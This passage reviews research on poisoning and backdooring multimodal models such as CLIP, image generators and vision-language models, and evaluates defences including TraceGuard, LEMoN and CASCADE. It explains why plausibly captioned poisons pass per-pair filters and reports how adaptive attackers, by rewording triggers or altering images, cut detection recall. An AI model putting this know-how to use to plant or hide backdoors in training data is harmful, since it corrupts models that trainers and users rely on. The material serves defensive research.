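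| WaNet | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |

On COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, targeted poisoning still succeeded 6.3% of the time, although the paper's text reports zero for all datasets. RoCLIP did much worse against targeted poisoning here than in its own paper. The poison rate may be the reason, but this paper gives it as both 0.05% and 0.5%.

Averaged over ten datasets, OTCCLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 10.4% for ordinary CLIP and 9.3% for RoCLIP. This probably overstates its advantage, because OTCCLIP trained for 32 passes, while the figures for the other two are identical to those Yang and colleagues published two years earlier from models trained for 24. The finer matching does seem to help in a fairer test, against a variant of OTCCLIP that chose captions by ordinary CLIP similarity. The variant's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.5%, compared with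 41.9% for OTCCLIP, and targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time against the variant and never against OTCCLIP.

It also takes more computation, because it has to solve a small optimisation problem for every pairing of an image with a caption in the pool. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this could limit its use on large datasets. For a million images and a pool of 10,000 captions, one matching pass requires solving 10 billion of these problems, whereas RoCLIP would calculate 10 billion distances between single vectors.

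## Why plausible poisons pass filters that judge one pair at a time

Most filters test whether a pair is well matched, typical or useful for training. A poisoned pair with an accurate caption can do well on all of these tests.

Suppose an attacker adds the same small patch to 300 accurately captioned photographs of bananas. Each pair may help the model recognise bananas, and the model would learn almost nothing about the patch from a single pair. The attack depends on what all 300 pairs have in common, which a filter can't measure by scoring each pair separately.

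### Frequency times average push

Li and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. Let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, such as labelling patched images "banana". The attack succeeds if adding the poisoned pairs to the clean corpus raises J by at least some amount κ.

They estimate this increase, ΔJ, with a first-order approximation, which treats each pair's effect on the model as small and adds the effects up. They group the poisoned pairs by the pattern z that they share. A pattern can be a visible trigger, such as the patch, or a repeated association, such as a politician's face with text about bananas. Then

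$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_{z}I(z),\qquad I(z)=p_z\,m_z$$

ε is the poison rate, p<sub>z</sub> is the share of the poisoned pairs that carry pattern z, m<sub>z</sub> is the average push those pairs give the model towards the target behaviour, and R is the approximation error. We can write m<sub>z</sub> = −∇J · ḡ<sub>z</sub>, where ḡ<sub>z</sub> is the average training gradient of the pairs carrying z. The sign is negative because training moves the model against the gradient.

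The average push depends on direction as well as size. 300 poisoned pairs that each push by 0.2 in the attacker's direction add up to 60, while 300 clean pairs that each push by 1 add up to zero if half push the opposite way. A poisoned pair can therefore have a weaker effect than many individual clean pairs and still contribute to a successful attack.

Li and colleagues assume that |R| is smaller than κ. The patterns then have to supply the rest of the increase, so at least one of them must satisfy

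$$I(z)\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}$$

where |𝒵| is the number of patterns. To reach this minimum, a pattern has to be common among the poisoned pairs, or its pairs have to push hard on average. A pair's CLIP score appears nowhere in the formula, and a good score puts no upper limit on I(z).

Whether the pushes cancel depends on how the pairs' gradients compare with one another. For n pairs with gradients g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>n</sub>,

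$$\lVert\bar g_z\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}g_j\cdot g_k$$

With 300 pairs, this sum has 90,000 terms. Of these, 300 involve a single pair and 89,700 compare two different pairs. A score calculated from one image and its caption includes none of those 89,700 comparisons.

### What the approximation does not prove

The assumption about R may not hold. R includes the interactions between pairs, and over thousands of training steps, the effect of one pair depends on what the model has learned from others. A successful backdoor also changes the model's behaviour a lot, and first-order approximations work best for small changes.

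The minimum also shrinks as the number of patterns grows. If an attacker uses 100 patterns, under the formula each can contribute a hundredth of the total, and none has to be conspicuous. Even a strong pattern may not be visible to a trainer who has only public encoders. Li and colleagues say this has to be tested, and they try to test it with the corpus-wide features they built on the argument.

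The argument also doesn't prove that a plausible pair can change the model much. A good CLIP score doesn't limit a pair's effect, but the training loss might, because an accurately captioned pair soon has only a small gradient. An attacker who keeps the captions accurate may therefore need more pairs. That would fit the results of Huang and colleagues, whose accurately captioned patch attack needed seven times the poison rate of their mismatched one.

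Li and colleagues also overgeneralize when they say that all the earlier filters judge pairs individually. Huang's detector scores each pair separately, but the score can reflect what the detection model learned from the poisoned pairs as a group. This is probably why the detector could identify patched images with accurate captions.

A control experiment supports the argument better than the formula does. Li and colleagues tested their combined ranking, which averages the CLIP score with three measures of crowding, on BadCLIP++, a backdoor designed to be hard to detect. Deleting the pairs it ranked most suspicious worked no better than deleting the same number at random. The attack succeeded 88.7% of the time with no deletion, 88.8% after random deletion, and 87.9% after ranked deletion. Deleting all the poison reduced the success rate to 5.6%.

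### Accurate captions with a trigger in the image

The patched bananas are the simplest kind of plausible poison, but the trigger doesn't have to be artificial. The Concept-Guided Backdoor, one of the attacks in the 2026 comparison, uses a concept that already appears in ordinary photographs and links it to a phrase the attacker chooses. An inspector looking for patches or strange colours would find nothing, because the attacker hasn't added anything to the image. Filtering by CLIP score caught 7.9% of these pairs.

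### Images that a model reads as something else

Slight image alterations like those that mislead a captioner can also produce plausible poison. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a banana, captions it accurately, and alters the image so that its embedding resembles that of a politician's portrait. The image and caption still match to a person. But because the model represents the image much like the portrait, training on the pair teaches it to describe the politician as a banana.

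*Shadowcast* applies this to models that write text about images. In one test, the poisoned pairs made a model identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. In another, the captions contained a longer message, and the model learned to describe junk food as healthy and nutritious. In MP-Nav, a later attack with similar aims, the attacker chooses more carefully which concepts to link and which images to use.

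In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used similar pairs against image generators, which learn in the opposite direction, from text to image. If a picture looks like a dog to a person but like a cat to the generator's encoder, captioning it as a dog teaches the generator to draw cats when asked for dogs. They released Nightshade as a tool for artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. A trainer might therefore find plausible poison made by people protecting their own pictures.

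Shan and colleagues also offer independent support for the collective argument. They reason that ordinary pairs about dogs vary so much that their training updates partly cancel. For their Nightshade attack, they therefore chose captions and target images that would all push the model in the same direction. About 100 of these pairs were enough to corrupt a concept, compared with 500 to 1,000 simple mismatched pairs. Altering the images does not seem to explain the gain, because an attack using Glaze, an earlier tool that also alters images, still needed 800 pairs. But Nightshade differs from the simple attack in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

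The Nightshade paper tests a filter that compares images with their captions, set to remove 10% of clean pairs. The filter caught 89% of the simple mismatched pairs and 47% of Nightshade's. That 47% is well above chance, but the filter left 159 of 300 poisoned pairs, more than the attack needed, and the attack's success rate fell by less than four percentage points. Removing pairs with unusually high training loss also caught 47%. Replacing every caption with one written by BLIP, a public captioning model, lowered the success rate by less than six points, because BLIP usually described the altered picture much as a person would.

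The reason seems to be that a generator's encoder has to preserve enough fine detail to reconstruct the picture, while CLIP's mostly captures what the picture shows. An alteration can therefore change the generator's encoding a lot and CLIP's very little. Shan and colleagues suggest that a similarity model adapted to respond to the same alterations as the generator's encoder might catch more of the poison, but they did not build one.

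### Natural captions on the wrong images

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes poisoned captions more convincing without changing the images. A caption about one kind of object often mentions a background that fits it badly, which weakens the association the attacker wants. The method favours captions whose backgrounds suit the target and generates new ones in the same style. The generated captions read more naturally than ordinary web captions as measured by perplexity, a common measure that is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. Their average perplexity was 409, compared with 755 for the originals.

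The method made targeted poisoning more effective. Yao and colleagues trained CLIP on a million CC3M pairs, with 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 chosen images. The model misclassified 23 of the 24, compared with 15 under an earlier attack that used existing captions about the target. When trained on a million YFCC pairs, it misclassified 22, compared with 16 under the earlier attack.

Even so, the CLIP score caught 93.7% of ToxicTextCLIP's pairs in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Each caption is natural English but describes something the image doesn't show, so the pair is still a mismatched poison. A filter that compares the caption with the image has a much better chance of catching it than a text-only filter, which could easily miss it.

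Defences that change the training may be less effective than they appeared in the 2026 comparison. RoCLIP stopped ToxicTextCLIP almost completely in that comparison, but when Yao and colleagues trained a model with RoCLIP on a million CC3M pairs, it still misclassified 17 of the 24 images. Their corpus was ten times larger than the one in the comparison, which may partly explain the difference.

### Where the CLIP score failed

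The CLIP score caught at most about a quarter of the poison in the five attacks below. The last column compares the attack success rates of models trained on the filtered and unfiltered corpus.

| Attack | Training data | Poison recall | Clean false-positive rate | Fall in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | About 3,500 pairs, fine-tuning | 0% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| MP-Nav | About 3,500 pairs, fine-tuning | 0% | 5.1% | 12.7 |
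| C² Attack | CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 5.1% | 2.0 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Composed retrieval, fine-tuning | 9.1% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| BadCLIP++ | 100,000 pairs from CC3M | 26.3% | 4.9% | 4.6 |

Deleting 5% of each corpus at random would have removed about 5% of the poison. The filter removed a smaller share than that against Shadowcast and C² Attack, so their poisoned pairs were less likely than clean ones to have very low scores. The result for MP-Nav is weaker evidence because the reported rates imply that its corpus contained only about 20 poisoned pairs, of which random deletion would have removed one on average.

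For the Text-Guided Backdoor, the type of data probably matters too, since even clean composed-retrieval pairs may score low. BadCLIP++ only partly evaded the filter, which found its poison about five times as often as chance would.

The falls in attack success are noisy. MP-Nav's success rate fell by nearly 13 points even though the filter removed none of its poison. The Text-Guided Backdoor's success rate fell by 47.7 points, but its rate without any defence ranges from 26% to 80% in different parts of the preprint. The recall figures are more reliable here because they don't depend on how a particular training run turned out.

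Some measures of a single pair can still catch poison despite these failures. A rule that flagged images in the most crowded neighbourhoods would have caught 75% of MP-Nav's poison while flagging 5% of the clean pairs. But the same rule would have caught only 3% of Shadowcast's poison, and a trainer doesn't know which attack to expect.

### What plausibility costs the attacker

Keeping pairs plausible limits what an attacker can use. For the banana backdoor, he needs real pictures of bananas. If he alters an image, the change has to be small enough to escape notice but strong enough to mislead an encoder he may not have access to. *Shadowcast* reports that the attack was generally weaker when the attacker prepared the images with a different model from the one being trained. Compressing the images as JPEGs before training stopped the attack from working well in only one of four tests.

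Some attacks that use plausible pairs hardly work. CBV, another attack on models that write text about images, keeps its training pairs correctly labelled. When Li and colleagues reproduced it without a defence, it succeeded only 4.4% of the time. Huang's patch attack with accurate captions also did poorly against a vision transformer.

Nightshade needed fewer pairs than the mismatched attack, so careful selection can apparently more than make up for the limits that plausibility imposes. The extra computation is also modest. Preparing a Nightshade image took 94 seconds on one GPU, so 100 would take about two and a half hours.

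### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Much of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a trainer adapts an existing model to a small dataset. In the *Shadowcast* experiments, 50 poisoned pairs made the model give the wrong name for a politician more than 95% of the time and the wrong meaning for a dashboard warning light more than 80% of the time. But those 50 pairs made up 1.4% of the fine-tuning dataset, and the same share of the English pairs in LAION-5B would be over 30 million.

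The image encoder also stayed fixed during that fine-tuning, so if it encoded an altered banana photograph much like the politician's portrait at the start, it would still do so at the end. CLIP pretraining updates the image encoder, so the encoder could learn to tell the altered photographs from real portraits, and the attack might then fail. Neither *Shadowcast* nor the 2026 comparison tests this.

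The table shows how far researchers have taken each attack. The success rates measure different things, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Training | Corpus | Poisoned pairs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with accurate captions | CLIP from scratch | 2.3 million | About 1,600 | 95% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | CLIP from scratch | 1 million | 35 per target image | 96% |
| Nightshade | Image generator from scratch | 1 million | 200 per concept | 96% |
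| Nightshade | Update of an existing generator | 100,000 new pairs | 200 per concept | 87% to 91% |
| Shadowcast | Fine-tuning | About 3,500 | 50 | Over 80% to over 95% |
| MP-Nav | Fine-tuning | About 3,500 | About 20 | 94% |

Li and colleagues also classify BadCLIP++ as a pretraining attack, with training on 100,000 pairs. But the model was about 98% accurate on clean images, which is hard to reach from scratch with so little data. Training may therefore have started from an already trained model, or the test may have been easy.

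Huang and colleagues also included the patch with accurate captions in their detection tests on Conceptual 12M, the largest pretraining corpus used for any plausible poison discussed here. The LAION-400M experiment by Carlini and colleagues was much larger, but its poisoned pairs were mismatched. No one knows how well plausible poison works in pretraining on hundreds of millions of pairs or more.

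Nightshade suggests roughly how many poisoned pairs an attacker might need. When Shan and colleagues added more clean pairs about a concept to their million-pair corpus, the number of poisoned pairs needed for 90% success rose in proportion, staying at about 2% of the clean pairs related to that concept. The larger generators they tested had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pairs. If the same proportion held at that scale, poisoning one concept would take about 20,000 pairs. This estimate extrapolates from a much smaller model and applies only to training from scratch. When the attacker targeted an update of the larger generators with 100,000 new pairs, about 200 poisoned pairs were enough.

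## Detection from patterns shared across the corpus

If a poisoned pair looks normal by itself, a filter can still compare it with the rest of the corpus. For example, the filter can find the images most similar to the pair's image and check whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It can also find the captions most similar to the pair's caption and check whether their images resemble the pair's image.

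The politician's portrait captioned "a ripe banana on a kitchen table" is inconsistent with its neighbors, whether they are found by image or by caption. The nearest images are other portraits, whose captions describe people, and the nearest captions belong to pictures of bananas.

Running both checks helps because repetition can defeat one of them. If an attacker posts 100 copies of the portrait, each copy's nearest images are the other copies, whose captions also mention bananas, so the check that starts from the image finds nothing wrong. The check that starts from the caption still works if the corpus has plenty of real banana captions, because most of those come with pictures of bananas.

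### LEMoN and ordinary caption errors

Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, used this two-way comparison to find wrong captions. Their score adds the results to the ordinary distance between an image x and its caption y:

$$s=d(x,y)+\beta s_n+\gamma s_m,\qquad s_n=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}d(y,y_j)\,e^{-\tau_1 d(x,x_j)}\,e^{-\tau_2 d(x_j,y_j)}$$

The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity of two CLIP embeddings, and the sum runs over the k pairs whose images are nearest to x. A neighbour counts for less if its image is far from x or if its own caption fits it badly, since that caption may be wrong. The term s<sub>m</sub> does the same for the pairs with the nearest captions. β and γ set the weights of the two neighbour terms, and a high score suggests that the caption is wrong.

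To test the score, the researchers gave 40% of the pairs in four datasets a caption from another pair. The table shows the AUC for telling the altered pairs from the rest.

| Dataset | CLIP similarity | LEMoN, tuned | LEMoN, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k (photographs) | 94.8% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| COCO (photographs) | 93.8% | 95.6% | 92.0% |
| Film posters and plot summaries | 85.1% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
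| Chest X-rays and radiology reports | 64.1% | 70.4% | 66.3% |

Comparing a pair with its neighbours adds little when the images are photographs. Tuning LEMoN requires a few hundred pairs already marked as right or wrong, but a trainer looking for unknown poison has no marked examples of it. With fixed settings, LEMoN did worse than plain CLIP similarity on three of the four datasets.

Zhang and colleagues did not design these tests with an attacker in mind. They prove that the neighbour score beats chance under certain conditions, including that the same share of every pair's neighbours is mislabelled. Random errors might roughly meet this condition, but an attacker who plants 100 copies of one portrait violates it, because nearly all of a copy's neighbours are poisoned and almost none of a clean pair's are.

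### TraceGuard's six features

Li and colleagues built the TraceGuard filter on their argument about collective influence. It combines neighbour comparisons with a search for repeated text. It uses a public CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and ten neighbours per pair. Unlike Huang's detector, it does not need a model trained on the suspect corpus.

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
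| Neighbour support, image to text | How similar the pair's caption is to the captions of the nearest images | Low |
| Neighbour support, text to image | How similar the pair's image is to the images of the nearest captions | Low |
| Support gap | How much closer the neighbours are in one modality than in the other | High |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether going to similar images and then to similar captions leads to different pairs than the reverse order | High |
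| Text-span frequency | How much of the corpus contains the caption's most common short phrase | High |
| Erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises when the software deletes one phrase from the caption | High |

For pair i, the image-to-text support is

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)} e(y_i)\cdot e(y_j)$$

where N<sub>x</sub>(i) is the set of k pairs with the nearest images and e(y) is a caption's embedding, scaled to length 1 so that the product is a cosine similarity.

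Suppose k is 3 and the portrait's nearest images have the captions "the minister at a press conference", "a man in a dark suit" and "portrait of the new chairman". If the banana caption's similarities to these are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.45 (all numbers here are invented), its support is 0.45. A clean portrait's caption, "the mayor at her desk", might have similarities of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.72 to the captions of that portrait's nearest images, for a support of 0.72.

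The same example gives two other features. If the three images have an average similarity of 0.85 to the portrait, the gap in this direction is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. The clean portrait's gap is only 0.13 if its images are equally close. If deleting "ripe banana" from the caption raises its support to 0.53, the erasure gain is 0.53 − 0.45 = 0.08.

A real photograph of a banana with a patch in the corner is much harder to detect this way. Its nearest images also show bananas, and their captions are about bananas too, so its support should be high and its gap small. "Banana" isn't a rare phrase either. Li and colleagues did not include this simple attack among the 19 they tested on TraceGuard, so their results don't show whether it would work.

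The best feature for detecting poisoned pairs depended on the attack. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement alone caught 90% of Shadowcast's poisoned pairs, and span frequency caught all of the Text-Guided Backdoor's. No single feature caught more than 28% of BadCLIP's.

### Choosing what to delete

TraceGuard has to choose both which pairs to delete and how many, without knowing the poison rate. It works as follows:

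1. It ranks all pairs by each feature and converts the positions to percentiles.
2. It combines the percentiles into five rankings. One merges the two directions of neighbour support. Two take the higher of a pair's erasure-gain percentile and its percentile for either span frequency or the support gap. One uses neighbour disagreement alone, and one uses each pair's highest percentile across all six features.
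3. It counts how many of the five rankings place a pair in their top 10%, which gives each pair a count from 0 to 5.
4. It picks a ranking whose top pairs also have high counts and treats a top fraction p of it as suspicious.
5. It looks for phrases that are common among the suspicious pairs but rare in the corpus, and forms an alternative set of all pairs containing them. It can also form a smaller set by cutting a ranking where the feature's values drop sharply.
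6. It deletes the alternative set that stands out most, or the original set if no alternative stands out enough.

To choose p in step 4, it tries eleven fixed fractions from 1% to 70%. For each one, it calculates the contrast c, the average count inside the suspicious set minus the average outside. Among the fractions with a contrast of at least 1, it picks the one with the highest p(c − 2). The table illustrates this with invented contrasts.

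| Fraction p | Contrast c | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.050 |
| 20% | 1.8 | −0.040 |

Here TraceGuard would start with the top 5%. If no fraction had enough contrast, it would start with 1%, so it always deletes something, even from a corpus without poison.

The revision in step 5 greatly improved filtering for MP-Nav. The original suspicious set contained only 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean pairs. After revision, TraceGuard removed all of the poison and 4.4% of the clean pairs.

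### Results on 19 attacks

On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. It caught at least 90% of the poisoned pairs in every attack, while no other filter in the comparison averaged above 47%. The share of clean pairs it removed ranged from zero on three corpora to 16.2% on the one for BadMLLM, an attack on models that write text about images.

After training on the filtered data, the attack measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 settings and at most 10% in 17. The two exceptions were ToxicTextCLIP and TokenSwap. TraceGuard missed enough of the ToxicTextCLIP poison to sustain that attack. TokenSwap, an attack on captioning models, still succeeded 39.2% of the time. In a separate control run, its success rate after filtering was only 6.3%, so a single training run is not a reliable measure of that attack.

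These results come from an unreviewed preprint. The experiments used fairly high poison rates and at most about 592,000 pairs per corpus, so applying the results to rarer poison or to corpora with billions of pairs is an extrapolation.

The best evidence that TraceGuard picks the right pairs is a comparison with other rules that delete the same number of pairs. The team trained three models for each rule and averaged their attack success rates.

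| Pairs deleted | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random pairs, same number | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Ranked by CLIP score and crowding, same number | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| TraceGuard's choice | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All poisoned pairs and no others | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Against these three attacks, TraceGuard did about as well as a filter with perfect knowledge of the poison. Discarding data alone was not enough.

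TraceGuard's performance also depends on how it combines the features. In another control, the team averaged all six percentiles into one ranking and deleted as many pairs as TraceGuard had. Across five attacks, the attack success rate was between 24% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for TraceGuard. Averaging can hide poisoned pairs that stand out on only one or two features.

### Deletions from clean corpora

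Li and colleagues also ran TraceGuard on data without planted poison. It deleted 5% of CC3M, 10% of the COCO training set and 5% of the COCO validation set.

When they mixed equal numbers of pairs from these three sources and CIRR, a composed-retrieval dataset, it deleted 20%. The losses were very uneven:

| Source in the mixed corpus | Share deleted |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO training set | 7.1% |
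| COCO validation set | 5.7% |

Filtering removed about eight times as large a share of CC3M when it was part of the mixture as when it was filtered alone. CC3M's web captions are less uniform than COCO's human-written ones, which may make its pairs look unusual by comparison. A trainer who combines web data with curated datasets could therefore lose much of the web data, including rare names and subjects that the curated datasets lack. Filtering each source separately might avoid this, at least for CC3M.

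The number of deleted pairs is also weak evidence of whether a corpus contains poison. TraceGuard deleted 5% of clean CC3M and 5% of the CC3M sample that contained BadCLIP++. Agreement between features didn't establish whether poison was present either. TraceGuard deleted 43.5% of the clean CC3M pairs that were in the top 10% for at least three features.

### Results with other encoders

The team repeated the 19 detection tests with four other public models and the same settings. Averaging the published recalls gives a much less favourable picture than the headline figure:

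| Encoder | Mean recall, 19 attacks | BadCLIP++ | C² Attack | Shadowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 1% | 99.6% | 3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 10.3% | 0% | 100% |

A more accurate model does not necessarily help TraceGuard detect more poison. CLIP ViT-B/16 usually classifies images better than ViT-B/32, but TraceGuard missed almost all of BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs when it used ViT-B/16. High recall could also require deleting many clean pairs. With OpenCLIP, catching all of Shadowcast's poisoned pairs meant deleting half of the clean ones.

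Only three attacks had the same recall and the same clean losses with every encoder. The results may vary partly because the thresholds for contrast and repeated phrases suit the default encoder's embeddings better than the others'. A trainer can't tell in advance which encoder will expose an unknown attack. Running several encoders and deleting every pair that any of them flags would raise recall, but it would also delete more clean pairs.

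### Several attacks in one corpus

A web corpus may contain poison from unrelated attackers. To simulate this, the team put 600 poisoned pairs from several attacks into a corpus of 100,000. With equal numbers from four attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the pairs from the patch backdoor, BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP, but only one of the 150 from BadCLIP++ (0.67%).

The result reversed when the patch backdoor and BadCLIP++ were the only attacks in the corpus. The detector caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison but only 4.7% of the patch backdoor poison. It had caught all of the patch backdoor poison when that was the only attack.

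The method's last step probably explains these failures. TraceGuard deletes only one suspicious set, because merging several could bring in unrelated clean pairs. If that set contains one attack's phrases, poison from another attack can stay in the corpus. A trainer could run the filter again on what remains, though each run would delete more clean data.

### Attackers who know the method

Li and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. The attacker could reword the poisoned text to repeat fewer phrases, or alter the images slightly so that their neighbours matched the text better. The team tried each method alone and both together on three attacks. The table shows some of the results, with success rates averaged over three training runs.

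| Attack | Attacker's change | Success without filter | Poison recall | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings and altered images | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Altered images | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
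| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

For BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, rewording did not help the attacker, and altering the images ruined the attack. This supports the idea that some attacks depend on the patterns TraceGuard looks for. But the attacker used one optimisation method with 40 steps and two restarts, and a better method might preserve more of the attack.

The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample. With just two wordings, the filter's recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, while the attack's success rate rose from 26.5% to 33.9%. That rise may be chance, since success rates varied widely between training runs, but the fall in recall doesn't depend on training. Rewording some text is also easy and needs no access to a model.

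### Conflicting results at low poison rates

The published percentages imply that the BadCLIP++ corpus in the main comparison had a poison rate of about 0.3%, or about 300 poisoned pairs in 100,000. TraceGuard deleted 5.00% of the corpus, including all the poisoned pairs and 4.72% of the clean ones.

In a separate test that varied the poison rate, TraceGuard caught none of BadCLIP++'s poison at any of the four rates below 5%. It deleted 10% of each corpus, so deleting the same number of pairs at random would have caught more. At a rate of 20%, it caught all the poison, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4%.

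The corpora may have differed greatly in size. For the rate test, the team resampled clean and poisoned pairs to a fixed total, which the preprint doesn't give. If they reused the 300 or so poisoned pairs from the main comparison, a rate of 20% would limit the corpus to about 1,500 pairs, and at that size any rate below 5% would leave fewer than 75 poisoned pairs. TraceGuard may need a minimum number of poisoned pairs before a shared pattern stands out.

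The tests with several attacks fit this explanation. TraceGuard found BadCLIP++ when 300 of the corpus's 100,000 pairs came from that attack and missed it when 150 did. But the other attacks in the corpus had also changed, so the smaller number of pairs may not be why TraceGuard missed it.

More poison didn't always make detection easier. For the Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% at a 10% poisoning rate to 3.4% at 20%. For TokenSwap at 25%, TraceGuard caught all the poison by deleting half the corpus, including a third of the clean pairs. Until someone repeats these tests on corpora of known size, the 100% recall for BadCLIP++ is established for only one corpus and one encoder.

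### CASCADE: searching for captions like the suspected ones

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, propose a rival method called CASCADE. It starts with the most mismatched pairs and uses their captions to look for others like them:

1. Part of a captioning model turns each image's embedding into a text embedding that describes the image. The software calculates how similar the image is to this text and to its scraped caption, and takes the difference.
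2. It fits three overlapping bell curves to the differences. It accepts pairs that clearly belong to the lowest curve as clean, and treats the 100 pairs with the largest differences as suspected poison.
3. It compares the caption of every remaining pair with the 100 suspected captions, and deletes the pair if its caption fits in with them.

For step 3, let A(y) be one minus the average cosine similarity between caption y and the suspected captions y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>100</sub>, leaving out y itself if it is one of them. The method then calculates

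$$p(y)=\frac{1+\#\{j:A(y_j)\ge A(y)\}}{101}$$

and keeps the pair if p(y) is at most ε. Suppose a caption is farther from the suspected captions than all but two of them are from the rest. Then p is 3/101, or about 0.03, and the filter keeps the pair if ε is 0.05.

In theory, this rule keeps at most a share ε of the poisoned pairs that reach step 3. But the guarantee assumes that the 100 suspected pairs are like a random sample of the poison, when they are the most mismatched pairs and some may be clean. Chen and colleagues call the assumption idealised but argue that it holds well enough because most of the 100 were poisoned in their tests.

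That would not be true if the poison were rare. If an attacker plants only three pairs, at least 97 of the 100 suspected captions are clean. Ordinary captions might then fit in with the suspected ones about as well as they fit in with one another, so the rule could delete most of the pairs it examines. The same could happen in a corpus with no poison.

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on CC3M with nine attacks at a poison rate of 0.5%, or about 16,000 pairs. CC3M is more than five times larger than any corpus in TraceGuard's tests. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE had to delete 5.8% of the clean pairs on average, compared with 7.9% for Huang's detector and 45.8% for the CLIP score. Attack success after training fell from an average of 80.4% to 0.1%. Chen's models almost certainly started from pretrained weights, because they reached nearly 60% on ImageNet, while Huang's models, trained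 from scratch on CC3M, reached only 16% to 17%.

Some of the figures for the competing methods can't be right. The paper reports that Huang's detector caught all of the blended-picture poison while flagging 3.3% of the clean pairs, which would imply an AUC of at least 96.7%, but it gives the AUC as 84.5%. The figures for the patch attack have the same problem, so the small advantage over Huang's detector is uncertain.

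Even so, Huang's detector had an average AUC of 93% in this comparison, which suggests that its near-total failure in the 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues came from how they ran it. Li and colleagues also reported both that the CLIP score catches most of BadCLIP's poison and that it catches almost none. Its AUC of 90% on that attack in this comparison supports the first finding.

CASCADE also did fairly well against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker optimised the trigger to make the images match the false captions better, and replaced the repeated caption templates with varied descriptions of the target. Catching all the poison then required deleting 11.4% of the clean pairs, about twice as many as before. CASCADE has not been compared directly with TraceGuard.

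## How many poisons can remain, and what filtering costs

TraceGuard has the best average results of any filter tested on a wide range of attacks, so its figures give an optimistic estimate for a large corpus. Suppose a trainer has a billion image-caption pairs and attackers have poisoned 0.01% of them, the rate at which Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor worked about half the time. The table applies the average recall (98.4%) and clean false-positive rate (5.4%) that Li and colleagues report for TraceGuard. No one has run this experiment, so the table's numbers are calculated from those rates.

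| | In the corpus | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 100,000 | 98,400 | 1,600 |
| Clean pairs | 999.9 million | about 54 million | about 946 million |

The filter lowers the poison rate from one pair in 10,000 to about one in 590,000. But it deletes about 549 clean pairs for every poisoned one. If ε is the poison rate, R the recall and F the clean false-positive rate, the share of deleted pairs that are poisoned is

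$$\frac{\epsilon R}{\epsilon R+(1-\epsilon)F}=\frac{0.0000984}{0.0000984+0.0539946}\approx 0.18\%$$

Even a filter that caught every poisoned pair would raise the poisoned share of deleted pairs to only 0.185%. For half of the deleted pairs to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues warn against treating a deletion as proof that a contributor meant harm, and in this example more than 99.8% of the deleted pairs are clean.

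### Why 1,600 may be too low

TraceGuard's recall averaged 98.4% across the 19 attacks. It caught every poisoned pair in 11 of them, 99.2% to 99.6% in five, and 90% to 92.1% in the other three. With 100,000 poisoned pairs, that would leave none, about 400 to 800, or about 7,900 to 10,000. The average would imply 1,600, which isn't close to the number a trainer would have left after any single attack.

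The recall may also be much lower when poison is this rare. In a separate test, TraceGuard found none of BadCLIP++'s poison at any of the four rates below 5%. Its design might also make it miss poison at a rate of 0.01%. Its initial suspicious set contains at least 1% of the corpus, or 10 million pairs here, so even if it included all 100,000 poisoned pairs, they would make up at most 1% of the set. TraceGuard then looks for phrases that cover a minimum share of the set, and the attacker's phrases might be too rare to qualify. It could still isolate the poison if one of its features dropped sharply just below the poisoned pairs, but Li and colleagues haven't tested this on a corpus of a billion pairs.

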